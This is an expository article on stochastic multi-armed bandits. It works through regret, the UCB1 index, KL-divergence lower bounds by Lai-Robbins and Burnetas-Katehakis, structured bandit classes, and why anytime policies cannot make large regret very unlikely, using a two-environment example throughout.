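# Stochastic bandit algorithms that must work across a set of possible environments: what can and cannot be guaranteed

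## The problem of choosing well without knowing which environment is the true one

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among a fixed number of options, each of which pays a random reward from an unknown distribution. After each choice, the chooser sees only the reward of the option taken. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who faces several machines and must decide which one to play each time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to William Thompson, who in 1933 was thinking of clinical trials, where a doctor has several treatments for one disease and must pick one for the next patient. Most applications now are online. For example, a website shows each visitor one of ten advertisements,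 earns something if the visitor clicks, and never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on another.

Every choice in such a problem earns a reward and yields information, and the best option for one may be bad for the other. A doctor who always prescribes whatever has worked best so far may be relying on a few lucky recoveries, but continuing to test the drug that looks worse can give more patients an inferior treatment.

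*Robustness of anytime bandit policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) considers a repeated choice among K ≥ 2 options, called arms. Arm k has a reward distribution ν_k on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean μ_k, and the list θ = (ν_1, ..., ν_K) is the environment. In each round, a policy (the rule or algorithm for choosing) picks an arm based on the arms and rewards so far, and receives an independent draw from that arm's distribution. The horizon n is the number of rounds, and the pull count T_k(n) is the number of those rounds in which the policy chose arm k. The largest mean is μ∗, and the gap of arm k, Δ_k = μ∗ − μ_k, is the average loss from playing that arm once. The smallest positive gap is Δ. The distributions never change, which is an idealisation. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that in real ad placement, the pool of available ads may change over time.

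The designer of the policy does not know θ, only a set Θ that contains it, called the class of environments. The larger the class, the less the designer knows. Θ might be every possible list of K distributions on [0, 1], or it might have θ as its single member, in which case there is nothing left to learn. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (Zhou, Wei and Zhang, 2024) separates unstructured classes, where each arm's distribution varies independently of the others, from structured ones, where the arms' distributions are related. For example, if the designer knows that two coins land heads with probabilities p and 1 − p, tossing either coin gives information about both. In an unstructured class, the only way to learn about an arm is to play it.

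### Two environments and one uninformative arm

Salomon and Audibert give a class of two environments in which most of the difficulties of the subject already appear. Arm 2 always pays exactly 1/2. Arm 1 pays either 1 or 0, and the probability that it pays 1 is 1/4 in the low environment and 3/4 in the high environment. The gap between the arms' mean rewards is 1/4 in both environments, but arm 2 is best in the low one and arm 1 is best in the high one. The designer knows all of these numbers but not which environment is true.

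Playing arm 2 never gives evidence about which environment is the true one, because its reward is 1/2 in both. This does little harm in the high environment, where arm 1 has the highest average reward and also provides the evidence. In the low environment, a policy does best by playing arm 2, but doing so can never confirm that arm 2 is the right choice. Only playing arm 1 can confirm it, and each such play reduces the reward by 1/4 on average.

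Take a policy that tries arm 1 three times, sees three zeros and settles on arm 2 for good. Three zeros have probability 27/64 in the low environment, where the decision is correct. In the high environment they still have probability 1/64, and the policy then loses 1/4 per round for ever, so its average loss grows in proportion to n. To avoid this the policy has to go back to arm 1 now and then, although in the low environment every return is a waste. (Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how many returns are needed: a number that grows like the logarithm of n.)

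Changing one number would remove the difficulty. If arm 2 gave a reward of 0.6 in the high environment and 0.5 in the low one, a single play of arm 2 would identify the environment, and a policy in the low environment would never need to play a worse arm to confirm that it was right. The size of a class of environments therefore matters less than whether playing the apparently best arm is enough to reveal a mistake.

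### Three versions of regret

Regret is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. Salomon and Audibert work mainly with the realised regret, R̂_n, which is the sum of the best arm's first n rewards minus the sum of the rewards the policy collected. Pseudo-regret replaces the actual rewards with their means. Each play of arm k then adds Δ_k, the gap between the best arm's mean and arm k's, so the total is Σ_k Δ_k T_k(n), where T_k(n) is the number of times the policy plays arm k in n rounds. Pseudo-regret is still random because these counts depend on the rewards the policy received. Realised regret and pseudo-regret have the same expectation, called the expected regret.

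The derivation is short. The best arm would have earned nμ∗ on average. Each play of arm k earns μ_k on average, whatever led the policy to choose it, because the reward is a fresh draw. The pull counts add up to n, so nμ∗ is also μ∗ times the sum of the average pull counts. Writing E_θ for an average in environment θ,

E_θ[R̂_n] = nμ∗ − Σ_k μ_k E_θ[T_k(n)] = Σ_k (μ∗ − μ_k) E_θ[T_k(n)] = Σ_k Δ_k E_θ[T_k(n)].

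Almost every proof in the field starts from this identity, because it reduces a question about reward to counting how often the policy plays each bad arm.

In the low environment, a policy that plays arm 1 in 200 of 10,000 rounds has a pseudo-regret of 50. Those 200 plays earned about 50, give or take about 6, where arm 2 would have earned 100, so the realised regret will typically lie between 44 and 56. The noise is this small because, under Salomon and Audibert's definition of the benchmark, the rewards that the policy collected from the best arm count in both the benchmark's total and the policy's. They cancel, so only plays of other arms contribute noise.

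Other benchmarks are much noisier. If one subtracts the collected rewards from the constant nμ∗, the randomness of all n rounds stays in, and it is of order √n. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) removes this noise term and studies pseudo-regret, on the ground that the fluctuations are typically far larger than the expected regret. A harsher benchmark is the arm that turned out best on the rewards actually drawn. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) considers arms that all have mean 1/2, where no policy can do anything wrong and the pseudo-regret is zero. Yet the luckier of two fair coins, each tossed 10,000 times, will show about 28 more heads than 5,000 on average, and that benchmark counts the 28 as regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conclude that against it one cannot in general hope for a bound better than order √n, while expected regret in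 the sense used here can stay logarithmic. (They use the word "pseudo-regret" for this expectation, which is a regular source of confusion between papers.)

### Optimism and the UCB1 index

One way to make a policy return to neglected arms is to have it act optimistically. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's general description, the policy considers all the environments that are plausible given the data, picks the one most favourable to the player, and does what would be best there. The policy earns well if this optimistic guess is right, and otherwise the lower-than-expected rewards correct the mistake by shrinking the set of plausible environments.

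Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a very simple policy called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". It plays each arm once. From then on, in round t, it plays the arm with the largest index

(average reward of arm k so far) + √(2 log t / T_k),

where T_k is the number of earlier plays of arm k and log is the natural logarithm. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the policy plays the arm, and creeps upwards while the policy leaves the arm alone.

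In the two-environment example, UCB1 might play arm 1 in round 1 and get 0, then play arm 2 in round 2 and get 0.5.

| Round | Plays of arm 1 | Average of arm 1 | Index of arm 1 | Plays of arm 2 | Index of arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.48 | 1 | 1.98 | arm 2, pays 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.68 | arm 2, pays 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 3 | 1.54 | arm 1, pays 1 |
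| 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 3 | 1.59 | arm 1, pays 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.81 | 3 | 1.64 | arm 1 |

By round 5, arm 1's bonus has grown enough to outweigh its poor early results, and UCB1 pulls it again. UCB1 also adds an uncertainty bonus to arm 2, although the designer knows exactly what reward arm 2 gives. The formula uses nothing about Θ except that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so UCB1 is widely applicable but somewhat wasteful when the designer knows more.

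Auer and colleagues proved that, for any reward distributions on [0, 1] and after any number n of rounds, the expected regret of UCB1 is at most

8 Σ (log n)/Δ_k + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_k,

where both sums run over the arms that are not optimal. Their argument looks at a round t in which UCB1 plays a bad arm k. At least one of three things must then be true. Either the best arm's index has fallen below its true mean, or the average of arm k lies above its true mean by more than the bonus, or the bonus of arm k is still larger than half its gap. The last becomes impossible once UCB1 has played arm k (8 log n)/Δ_k² times, and multiplying this count by the gap gives the main term of the bound. The other two are accidents of sampling. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives each a probability of at most t⁻⁴ for any particular pair of pull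 counts. Added up over all pull counts and all rounds, the accidents account for at most π²/3 further plays.

For the two-environment example with n = 10,000, the bound is about 296, but the actual regret should be a good deal lower. If the average reward of arm 1 equals its true value of 1/4 in the low environment, the two indices are equal once UCB1 has played arm 1 about 214 times, which gives a regret of about 54. Individual runs are also less smooth than such averages. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) plots typical runs with two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.85 and 0.8, in which UCB plays the worse arm several times in a row, then doesn't play it for a while.

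### Likelihood ratios and KL divergence

Likelihood ratios show how quickly rewards from arm 1 distinguish the low environment from the high one. A reward of 1 is three times as likely in the high environment (3/4 against 1/4), and a reward of 0 is three times as likely in the low one. Because the plays are independent, these ratios multiply, so seven ones and three zeros favour the high environment by 3⁷/3³ = 81 to 1.

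Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians take logarithms. Each 1 then adds log 3 to the evidence for the high environment and each 0 subtracts log 3. If the high environment is true, the average gain per toss is (3/4) log 3 − (1/4) log 3, or about 0.55. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

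the average log-likelihood ratio when p is true. It is zero only if p and q are the same. It need not be symmetric, although it happens to be for this pair. Compare a fair coin with one that has heads on both sides. If the coin in use is two-headed, each toss doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis, so the divergence is log 2. If the coin is fair, the first tail rules out the two-headed coin altogether and the divergence is infinite. Environments that one observation can eliminate will matter again, because a policy can tell them apart at almost no cost.

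When the divergence between two environments is small, it takes many samples to tell them apart. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) considers a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, and shows that any rule that identifies the coin correctly with probability 0.99 in each case needs more than 1/(4ε²) tosses. The divergence between the two cases is at most 2ε² for one toss, and so at most 2mε² for m tosses. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the two cases by at most ε√m. A rule that is right 99% of the time answers "biased" with probability 0.99 when the coin is biased and 0.01 when it is fair, a difference of 0.98, but with 1/(4ε²) tosses or fewer the difference cannot exceed 1/2. The constant is loose, but the dependence on ε is correct, so halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses needed.

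In a bandit problem, the policy's choice of arms determines how much evidence it gets about which environment is the true one. Each play of arm k adds, on average, the divergence between that arm's distributions in the two environments. In the two-environment example, arm 2 adds zero, so the expected total after n rounds is 0.55 times the expected number of plays of arm 1.

### What a guarantee can promise

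UCB1's bound on expected regret depends on the environment. As the gap Δ_k shrinks, the term (log n)/Δ_k grows without limit. The true expected regret does not, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal arms loses little reward, at most nΔ over n rounds with gap Δ. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the two limits cross at a gap of about 0.086, where each is close to 860. The figure of 860 is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every environment in the class, while 296 is an instance-dependent guarantee for environments with a gap of 1/4. Slivkins proves that every policy has an expected regret of order √(Kn) in some environment.

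The distinction depends on the order of two phrases. "For every environment there is a constant C such that the regret is at most C log n" allows a different, possibly very large, C for each environment. "There is a constant C such that for every environment the regret is at most C log n" requires the same C for all of them. The two statements are equivalent for a finite class, such as the two-environment example, because the largest of the finitely many constants works for every environment. With infinitely many environments, the constants may have no upper limit, in which case no single C works. Salomon and Audibert partly avoid this problem by measuring regret against (log n)/Δ rather than log n, so that small gaps alone do not rule out a uniform guarantee.

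A user who will run the policy only once may care more about the chance of a disaster than about the average. Salomon and Audibert therefore ask for constants C and C̃ such that, for every environment in Θ with Δ ≠ 0 and every n ≥ 2,

P_θ( R̂_n ≥ C (log n)/Δ ) ≤ C̃ / f(n),

where P_θ is probability in environment θ. The faster f grows, the stronger the promise. With f(n) = n, regret stays of order log n except with a probability of order 1/n. They also define a weak version, in which the constants may depend on the environment, and they use it for their impossibility results, since a proof that even the weak promise must fail disposes of the strong one too.

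Small tail probabilities imply a small average, because expected regret is at most the integral of P_θ(R̂_n ≥ x) over all x ≥ 0. The converse is false. For example, a policy for the two-environment example could lock onto the wrong arm from the start with probability (log n)/n. At n = 10,000, this happens about once in 1,100 runs and results in a regret of 2,500. These runs add only 2.3 to the expected regret, so a logarithmic bound on the average would not reveal them.

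It also matters whether the policy is given the horizon n. Salomon and Audibert call a policy that uses n a horizon policy and one that does not an anytime policy. UCB1 is an anytime policy. Its close relative UCB-H is a horizon policy that replaces log t with log n in the bonus. After 20 plays of each of two arms, UCB1 adds 0.61 to each average, while UCB-H with n = 10,000 adds 0.96. UCB-H therefore explores far more in the early rounds, when a few unlucky rewards could otherwise lead it to abandon a good arm, but it may do badly if the run ends early. Often n is unknown. For instance, when a game-playing program runs a bandit policy at each node of a search tree, the number of visits to a node is generally not known beforehand.

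Not knowing the horizon has little effect on average regret. Slivkins describes the doubling trick, which restarts a policy that needs to know the horizon in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, each time giving it the phase length as its horizon. A worst-case bound of order √n keeps its order but has a larger constant. A logarithmic bound gains an extra factor of log n because the regret from successive phases adds up. UCB1 avoids this extra factor because its bound holds for every n at once. Not knowing the horizon has a greater effect on the probability of large regret. Salomon and Audibert proved that no anytime policy can match the tail guarantee of UCB-H in the two-environment example.

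## The logarithmic cost of doing well in every environment (1985 to 1997)

In the two-environment example, a policy that plays arm 1 in every round has zero regret in the high environment but loses 1/4 per round in the low one. Every environment has a policy like this, which ignores its data and always plays the best arm, so no positive lower bound on regret can hold for all policies in a given environment. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, call such policies irrelevant and exclude them by putting conditions on the policy.

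The classical condition is consistency, which requires that a policy's expected regret divided by n^a tend to zero as n grows, for every environment θ in Θ and every power a > 0. An expected regret of 1,000 log n meets this condition and one of 0.01√n does not, although the second is smaller for any n likely to arise in practice. UCB1 is consistent because its regret bound is logarithmic in every environment. Failing in the low environment is enough to make "Always play arm 1" inconsistent.

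Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, describe an older scheme of Robbins's that meets only a weaker standard. The scheme tests each arm in increasingly rare rounds fixed in advance, and in all other rounds plays the arm with the higher average reward so far. If it tests arm 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and arm 2 in the round after each, the average reward per round converges to μ∗. But it still plays the worse arm at least about √n times, which is too many for consistency. (Lai and Robbins use "consistent" for the weaker standard.) A sparser schedule would test the worse arm less often, but how sparse it can safely be depends on the unknown environment, so they use the rewards observed so far to decide when to test.

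The answer involves a logarithm because wrongly dropping an arm causes a loss proportional to n, while the probability of doing so falls exponentially with the number of times the arm is played. As a rough calculation, suppose that in the low environment a policy plays arm 1 m times, sees a 1 in about a quarter of the plays, and drops the arm. Such data are less likely in the high environment by a factor of about e^(0.55m), where 0.55 is the KL divergence per play, but if they occur there, the policy loses about n/4. The expected loss from this mistake is roughly (n/4)e^(−0.55m), and to keep it below every positive power of n, the policy needs m to be at least about (log n)/0.55.

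### The lower bound for unrelated arms

Lai and Robbins assumed that the arms' distributions all come from one known family, with a single unknown number for each arm. Examples are Bernoulli distributions, which pay 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0, and normal distributions with a known variance. They proved that under any consistent policy, and for every arm k that is not optimal,

lim inf E_θ[T_k(n)] / log n ≥ 1 / KL(ν_k, ν∗),

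where ν∗ is the distribution of the best arm. The lim inf is the limit of the lowest values that the ratio still takes as n grows. Multiplying by the gap and adding over the arms turns this into a bound on expected regret of Σ Δ_k / KL(ν_k, ν∗) times log n. For normal rewards with variance σ², the divergence is Δ_k²/(2σ²), so arm k costs at least (2σ²/Δ_k) log n in the long run. Halving the gap quadruples the plays and doubles the regret.

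Take two Bernoulli arms with means 0.6 and 0.5. The divergence of the worse arm from the better one is

0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204,

so a consistent policy must eventually play the worse arm about 49 log n times, for a regret of 4.9 log n. At n = 10,000 the formula gives 451 plays and a regret of 45. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million adds only about 23 to the regret. The main term of the UCB1 bound is 80 log n for the same pair, about sixteen times as much.

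The best arm's distribution appears in the formula because Lai and Robbins assumed that for every distribution in the family, there are others with slightly higher means. The hardest possibility to rule out is then that arm k is slightly better than the best arm. Suppose instead that the designer knows each mean is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9, and the best arm's mean is 0.6. No arm can then be only slightly better than the best one, so the policy only has to rule out that a 0.5 arm has mean 0.9. This takes about 2 log n plays instead of 49 log n.

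Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended the theory to distributions with several unknown parameters. Their bound replaces the divergence from the best arm by

KL_inf(ν_k, μ∗) = inf { KL(ν_k, ν′) : ν′ is an allowed distribution for arm k with mean above μ∗ },

the divergence to the nearest allowed distribution that would make arm k the best. The number of plays is then at least (log n)/KL_inf in the limit. If no allowed distribution has so high a mean, KL_inf is infinite and the bound is void. A larger class offers more alternatives, which can only lower KL_inf and raise the cost, and in some very large classes KL_inf is zero. Garivier and colleagues later proved the bound for every class of distributions with finite means, without side conditions.

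### The proof by change of measure

The proof compares the true environment θ with an environment θ′ in which the neglected arm k is the best. The two environments differ only in arm k, which in θ′ has an allowed distribution ν′ with mean above μ∗. For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, ν′ could give a reward of 1 with probability 0.61. Write D for KL(ν_k, ν′).

Consider a complete record of n rounds, with the arms played and the rewards received. Its probability is a product of factors for the policy's choices and factors for the rewards. The policy reacts to the same record in the same way in both environments, so its choices contribute equal factors, and so do the rewards of all arms other than k. Only the rewards of arm k make a difference. Let L be the sum of log(ν_k(x)/ν′(x)) over the rewards x from arm k. The record is then e^L times as likely in θ as in θ′, and for any event A on which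 L is at most c,

P_θ(A) ≤ e^c P_θ′(A).

This inequality is the change of measure. It allows a fact about the policy's behaviour in θ′ to constrain its behaviour in θ.

This follows from consistency. In θ′ every arm except k is inferior, so for any a > 0 and large n the policy plays those arms at most n^a times on average. If it plays arm k only a small multiple of log n times, it plays the others nearly n times. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds x with probability at most m/x), this happens in θ′ with probability at most about n^(a−1).

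Now fix a small δ > 0 and suppose that in θ the policy plays arm k fewer than (1 − δ)(log n)/D times. Each play adds D to L on average. By the law of large numbers, L is therefore at most (1 − δ/2) log n, except with a probability that tends to zero. Putting c = (1 − δ/2) log n into the inequality gives

P_θ(too few plays and L ≤ c) ≤ n^(1−δ/2) · n^(a−1) = n^(a−δ/2),

which tends to zero if a is smaller than δ/2. So the probability that the policy plays arm k fewer than (1 − δ)(log n)/D times tends to zero. Since δ can be as small as one likes, and ν′ can be chosen so that D is as close as one likes to KL_inf, the bound follows. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, state the result in this form, which is stronger than a bound on the average: the policy makes the required plays in almost every run.

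Garivier and colleagues found a shorter route. For any two environments θ and θ′, and any number Z between 0 and 1 that one can compute from the record,

Σ_k E_θ[T_k(n)] KL(ν_k, ν′_k) ≥ kl(E_θ[Z], E_θ′[Z]),

where kl(p, q) is the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means p and q. The left side is the total evidence that the policy gathers on average, and no summary of the data can separate the environments better than the data themselves. With Z = T_k(n)/n, the average of Z is close to 0 in θ and extremely close to 1 in θ′, so the right side is nearly log n. The inequality holds at every n and does not require the environments to differ in only one arm.

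Lai and Robbins also constructed a policy that attains their bound, so the bound's constant cannot be improved. At each stage the policy takes the next arm in rotation as a candidate and compares it with the leader, the arm with the highest average among those played at least a fixed fraction of the time. For Bernoulli arms, it plays the candidate if the candidate's average is at least as high as the leader's, or if T_k times the divergence between the two averages is still below roughly log n. Otherwise there is enough evidence to pass over the candidate, and the policy plays the leader. Lai's 1987 paper *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gave simpler rules based on upper confidence bounds, which are also asymptotically optimal and did well at moderate horizons in his simulations.

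### Classes in which the arms are linked

In both theorems, the designer's knowledge about one arm gives no information about the others. In a structured class, an alternative environment may differ from the true environment θ in several arms at once, and every play of any of those arms gives evidence about which environment is the true one. Let θ′ be an environment in which the best arm of θ is no longer best. If Z is now the fraction of rounds given to θ's best arm, the inequality of Garivier and colleagues shows that the total evidence against θ′ must reach about log n.

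A consistent policy plays the best arm in almost all of the n rounds. If that arm's distribution differs at all between the true environment θ and an alternative θ′, the evidence distinguishing them grows in proportion to n and exceeds log n without any exploration. An alternative can therefore force logarithmic regret only if the arm that is best under θ has the same distribution in both environments.

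Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes*, worked this out for finite classes. In their control-theory model, a controller picks an action, which leads to a random state whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter, and the reward depends on the action and the state. They proved a lower bound on the loss of every "uniformly good" scheme (their name for consistency) and built a scheme whose loss equals it. Graves and Lai (1997), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov Chains*, extended this to infinite classes, with a parameter from a compact metric space, and to systems whose next state depends on the present one. Their rule uses the best control law in all but order log n of the first n rounds.

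Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, state the result for bandits with a unique best arm. Let Λ(θ) be the set of environments in Θ in which the best arm of θ has the same distribution as in θ but some other arm is better. Choose numbers η_k ≥ 0 to

minimise Σ_k η_k Δ_k, subject to Σ_k η_k KL(ν_k, ν′_k) ≥ 1 for every θ′ in Λ(θ).

Here η_k log n is the number of plays of arm k. Every consistent policy has expected regret of at least C(θ) log n in the limit, where C(θ) is the minimum. The problem has the same form as the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest mixture of foods that meets every nutritional requirement. The arms correspond to the foods, their gaps to the prices, and the alternatives in Λ(θ) to the nutritional requirements. When the arms are unrelated, an alternative can change arm k alone, so each arm has its own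 requirement, η_k KL_inf(ν_k, μ∗) ≥ 1, and these requirements again give the bound of Burnetas and Katehakis.

In the low environment of the two-environment example, Λ contains the high environment, because arm 2 always gives a reward of 1/2 in both and arm 1 is best in the high one. The only requirement is η_1 × 0.549 ≥ 1. The algorithm must therefore play arm 1 about 1.82 log n times, which adds 0.46 log n to the regret. In the high environment, arm 1 is best and its distribution differs between the two environments, so Λ is empty and C is zero.

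The policy must explore more if the designer knows only that rewards lie in [0, 1], so that the class is every pair of distributions on that interval. In the low environment, it now has to rule out a mean just above 1/2 for arm 1, rather than 3/4. Because 1/2 is much closer to the true mean of 1/4, this takes 7.6 log n plays of arm 1, about four times as many as before. In the high environment, the policy now needs about 1.44 log n plays of arm 2, a requirement it didn't have before. Arm 2 has only given rewards of 1/2, but it might also give 1 with probability slightly above 1/2, and each observed 1/2 roughly halves the likelihood of that.

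A simple policy for the two known environments comes close to the optimum. In round t, it plays arm 2 if the data favour the low environment by a likelihood ratio above t^1.1, and otherwise plays arm 1. In the high environment, the probability that this ratio ever reaches a value x is at most 1/x, a martingale fact that Lai and Robbins also use. The policy therefore plays arm 2 in round t with probability at most t^(−1.1), and summing over rounds gives an expected regret below 2.4, however long the policy runs. In the low environment with n = 10,000, the policy stops testing arm 1 once it has seen ten more zeros than ones from it, which takes 20 plays on average and adds 5 to the regret. The asymptotic formula gives a regret of 4.2, and UCB1's would be about 54.

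*Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) illustrates the same asymmetry with an advertising example. Each week a company either buys an advertisement with unknown average return or buys nothing, for a known return of zero. If the advertisement is profitable, the company learns this by continuing to buy it. If it loses money, the company must still buy it occasionally, forever, on a logarithmic schedule, because it learns nothing by abstaining. Lattimore and Munos also note that when C(θ) is zero, the theorem of Graves and Lai establishes only that the best achievable regret grows more slowly than log n, not whether it stays bounded.

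Links between arms can also change which arms need exploring. Suppose the arms are ten prices in increasing order, and average profit is known to rise to a single peak and then fall. Combes and colleagues report that only the two neighbours of the best price then need a logarithmic number of plays. If a more distant price were really the best, profit would rise all the way to it, so the neighbour on that side would also beat the price that looks best. Testing the neighbours is therefore enough.

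In other classes, the arms worth testing are ones that could never be best. Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, describe a "cheating code". Suppose there are 1,024 ordinary arms, the best with mean 1 and the others with mean 0.99, and that any one of the others might have mean 1.01 instead. Ten further arms have means of either 0 or 1/2, which encode the number of the best arm in binary. With normal noise of variance 1, testing the ordinary arms one by one adds about 51,000 log n to the regret. Reading the code adds at most 80 log n, even though each play of a code arm adds between 1/2 and 1. An optimistic policy never reads the code, because a code arm is not the best choice in any plausible environment. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, analyse the same conflict between reward and information in linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is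 a linear function of its known features. The policy of Combes and colleagues does not use optimism. In each round it solves the minimisation problem again with the estimated means, and it explores whenever some arm has been played less often than the solution requires.

### Finite horizons and rare bad runs

All these bounds concern the limit of large n, and at ordinary horizons the formulas can be far off. For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, 49 log n exceeds n until n reaches about 275. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best given the data, on six Bernoulli arms with means from 0.005 to 0.05. Its average regret over 500 runs stayed below the lower-bound formula until n was extremely large. This does not contradict the theory, because the formula is not a bound at finite n. At n = 10,000 it gives about 10,100 plays of the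 five inferior arms, more than there are rounds. They proved that under mild conditions regret grows almost linearly at first, while the data are too few to separate the arms. Logarithmic growth begins only after a transition phase, and an application with many arms may never reach that stage.

Asymptotic optimality can even be harmful at a finite horizon. Jun and Zhang show that an oracle that knows the true environment and follows the optimal quotas exactly can have worst-case regret over a class proportional to n. In the cheating-code example, if the code arms have means of 0 or 0.01 and the ordinary arms differ by only 0.00002, each code arm has a quota of 20,000 log n. The oracle then plays code arms for nearly the first three million rounds, with regret of about 1 per round, while playing any one ordinary arm throughout those rounds would give a total regret of at most 60. *Structure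 Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) accordingly aims for an algorithm that matches the optimal constant and explicitly controls the lower-order terms at finite n.

The bounds also do not limit the regret in rare bad runs, because consistency restricts only the average. The likelihood-ratio policy for the two-environment example has an expected regret below 2.4 in the high environment. But in about one run in 59,000, arm 1 at some point has returned ten more zeros than ones, and the policy then plays arm 2 in nearly all of the first 21,750 rounds, which results in a regret of about 5,400. Such runs add less than 0.1 to the expected regret.

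## Why large regret cannot be made very unlikely when the horizon is unknown (2002 to 2014)

The 2002 proof that UCB1 has logarithmic expected regret left open how far the regret of a single run can stray from the average. In *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007) were, to their knowledge, the first to study this question for policies based on upper confidence bounds. Their first aim was to explain why policies that estimate each arm's variance do well in experiments. They analysed one such policy, UCB-V, which gives a smaller bonus to arms with steadier rewards, and proved that its expected regret is logarithmic. They also found, unexpectedly, that regret far above the average is not especially rare. The journal version, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), warns that such policies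 might not suit a risk-averse decision maker.

For UCB1, the probability that regret exceeds C log n, where C is a large enough constant, shrinks very slowly, only as a power of 1/log n. When n grows from a million to a trillion, 1/log n halves, from 0.072 to 0.036, while 1/n falls by a factor of a million.

### How UCB1 gets stuck on the wrong arm

In the high environment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while arm 2 always gives 1/2. If UCB1 sees only zeros in its first s plays of arm 1, that arm's average is 0 and its index is √(2 log t / s). Arm 2's index is always above 1/2, so UCB1 plays arm 1 only while √(2 log t / s) > 1/2, that is, while s < 8 log t. If the zeros continue that long, UCB1 plays arm 1 at most about 8 log t times in the first t rounds and plays arm 2 in the rest. A run of 8 log t zeros has probability (1/4)^(8 log t) = t^(−11.1).

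This calculation does not depend on the horizon n. A run stuck for t rounds loses about t/4, so it loses more than C log n if it is stuck for a little over 4C log n rounds. The probability of that is at least about (4C log n)^(−11.1). UCB1 may well recover afterwards, but pseudo-regret never decreases, so the early loss is still in the total at round n.

A run can also end without the policy ever finding the best arm. Audibert and colleagues describe a distribution of pseudo-regret with two humps, one at order log n, where the policy has found the best arm, and a much smaller one at order Δn, where it never has. The probability of the second hump is a power of 1/n. Between the two, the chance that UCB-V's regret exceeds z is roughly z^(−ζ) for every z above some multiple of log n, where ζ > 1 is the constant that multiplies log t in the bonus. Analogous results hold for UCB1. Raising ζ makes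 large regret less likely, but it also increases exploration and so raises the average regret.

Audibert and colleagues proved that the pseudo-regret has exponentially small tails in environments where the best arm's rewards never fall as low as the second-best arm's mean. In these environments, low early rewards cannot make the best arm look worse than the second-best arm really is. The low environment meets this condition, because its best arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other arm averages 1/4. Large regret is therefore very unlikely for UCB1 in the low environment, but not in the high environment.

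### What changes when the policy knows n

Salomon and Audibert define UCB1(ρ) as UCB1 with ρ log t in place of 2 log t in the bonus. For every ρ > 1/2, the probability that its regret exceeds a suitable multiple of (log n)/Δ is at most a constant times 1/(log n)^(2ρ−1). UCB1 has ρ = 2, so its bound is proportional to 1/(log n)^3. When ρ < 1/2, even the expected regret is no longer logarithmic and can grow like a power of n.

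The exponent 2ρ − 1 comes from a counting argument that Audibert and colleagues used for UCB-V. If a bad arm k is played more than u times, then at the round of its (u + 1)th play, either its index is above μ∗ or the best arm's index is at most μ∗.

If u is at least 4ρ(log n)/Δ_k², the bonus of arm k after u plays is at most Δ_k/2, half its gap. Its index can then exceed μ∗ only if its average reward exceeds its true mean by more than Δ_k/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most n^(−2ρ), which is negligible.

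The other, more serious possibility is that the best arm's average falls so far below its true mean that its bonus does not make up the difference. If the best arm has had s plays when this happens, at least u + s rounds have passed, so its bonus is at least √(ρ log(u + s) / s). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a shortfall is at most (u + s)^(−2ρ). Summing over all s ≥ 1 gives at most u^(1−2ρ)/(2ρ − 1). Since u is a multiple of log n, this bound is proportional to a power of 1/log n.

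UCB-H uses log n in place of log t, so each term in the last sum becomes n^(−2ρ). There are at most n terms, so the total is at most n^(1−2ρ), or n^(−3) for ρ = 2. In the high environment, an unlucky start now requires about 8 log n zeros rather than 8 log t, and its probability is n^(−11.1).

Salomon and Audibert state a stronger theorem for UCB-H, with a bound of order n^(−β) for every β > 0. This cannot hold for β above 11.1 when ρ is fixed at 2, because the run of zeros just described causes regret of about n/4 and no choice of constants makes it less likely. A larger ρ gives a higher power, but any fixed power of 1/n is enough for the comparison with UCB1.

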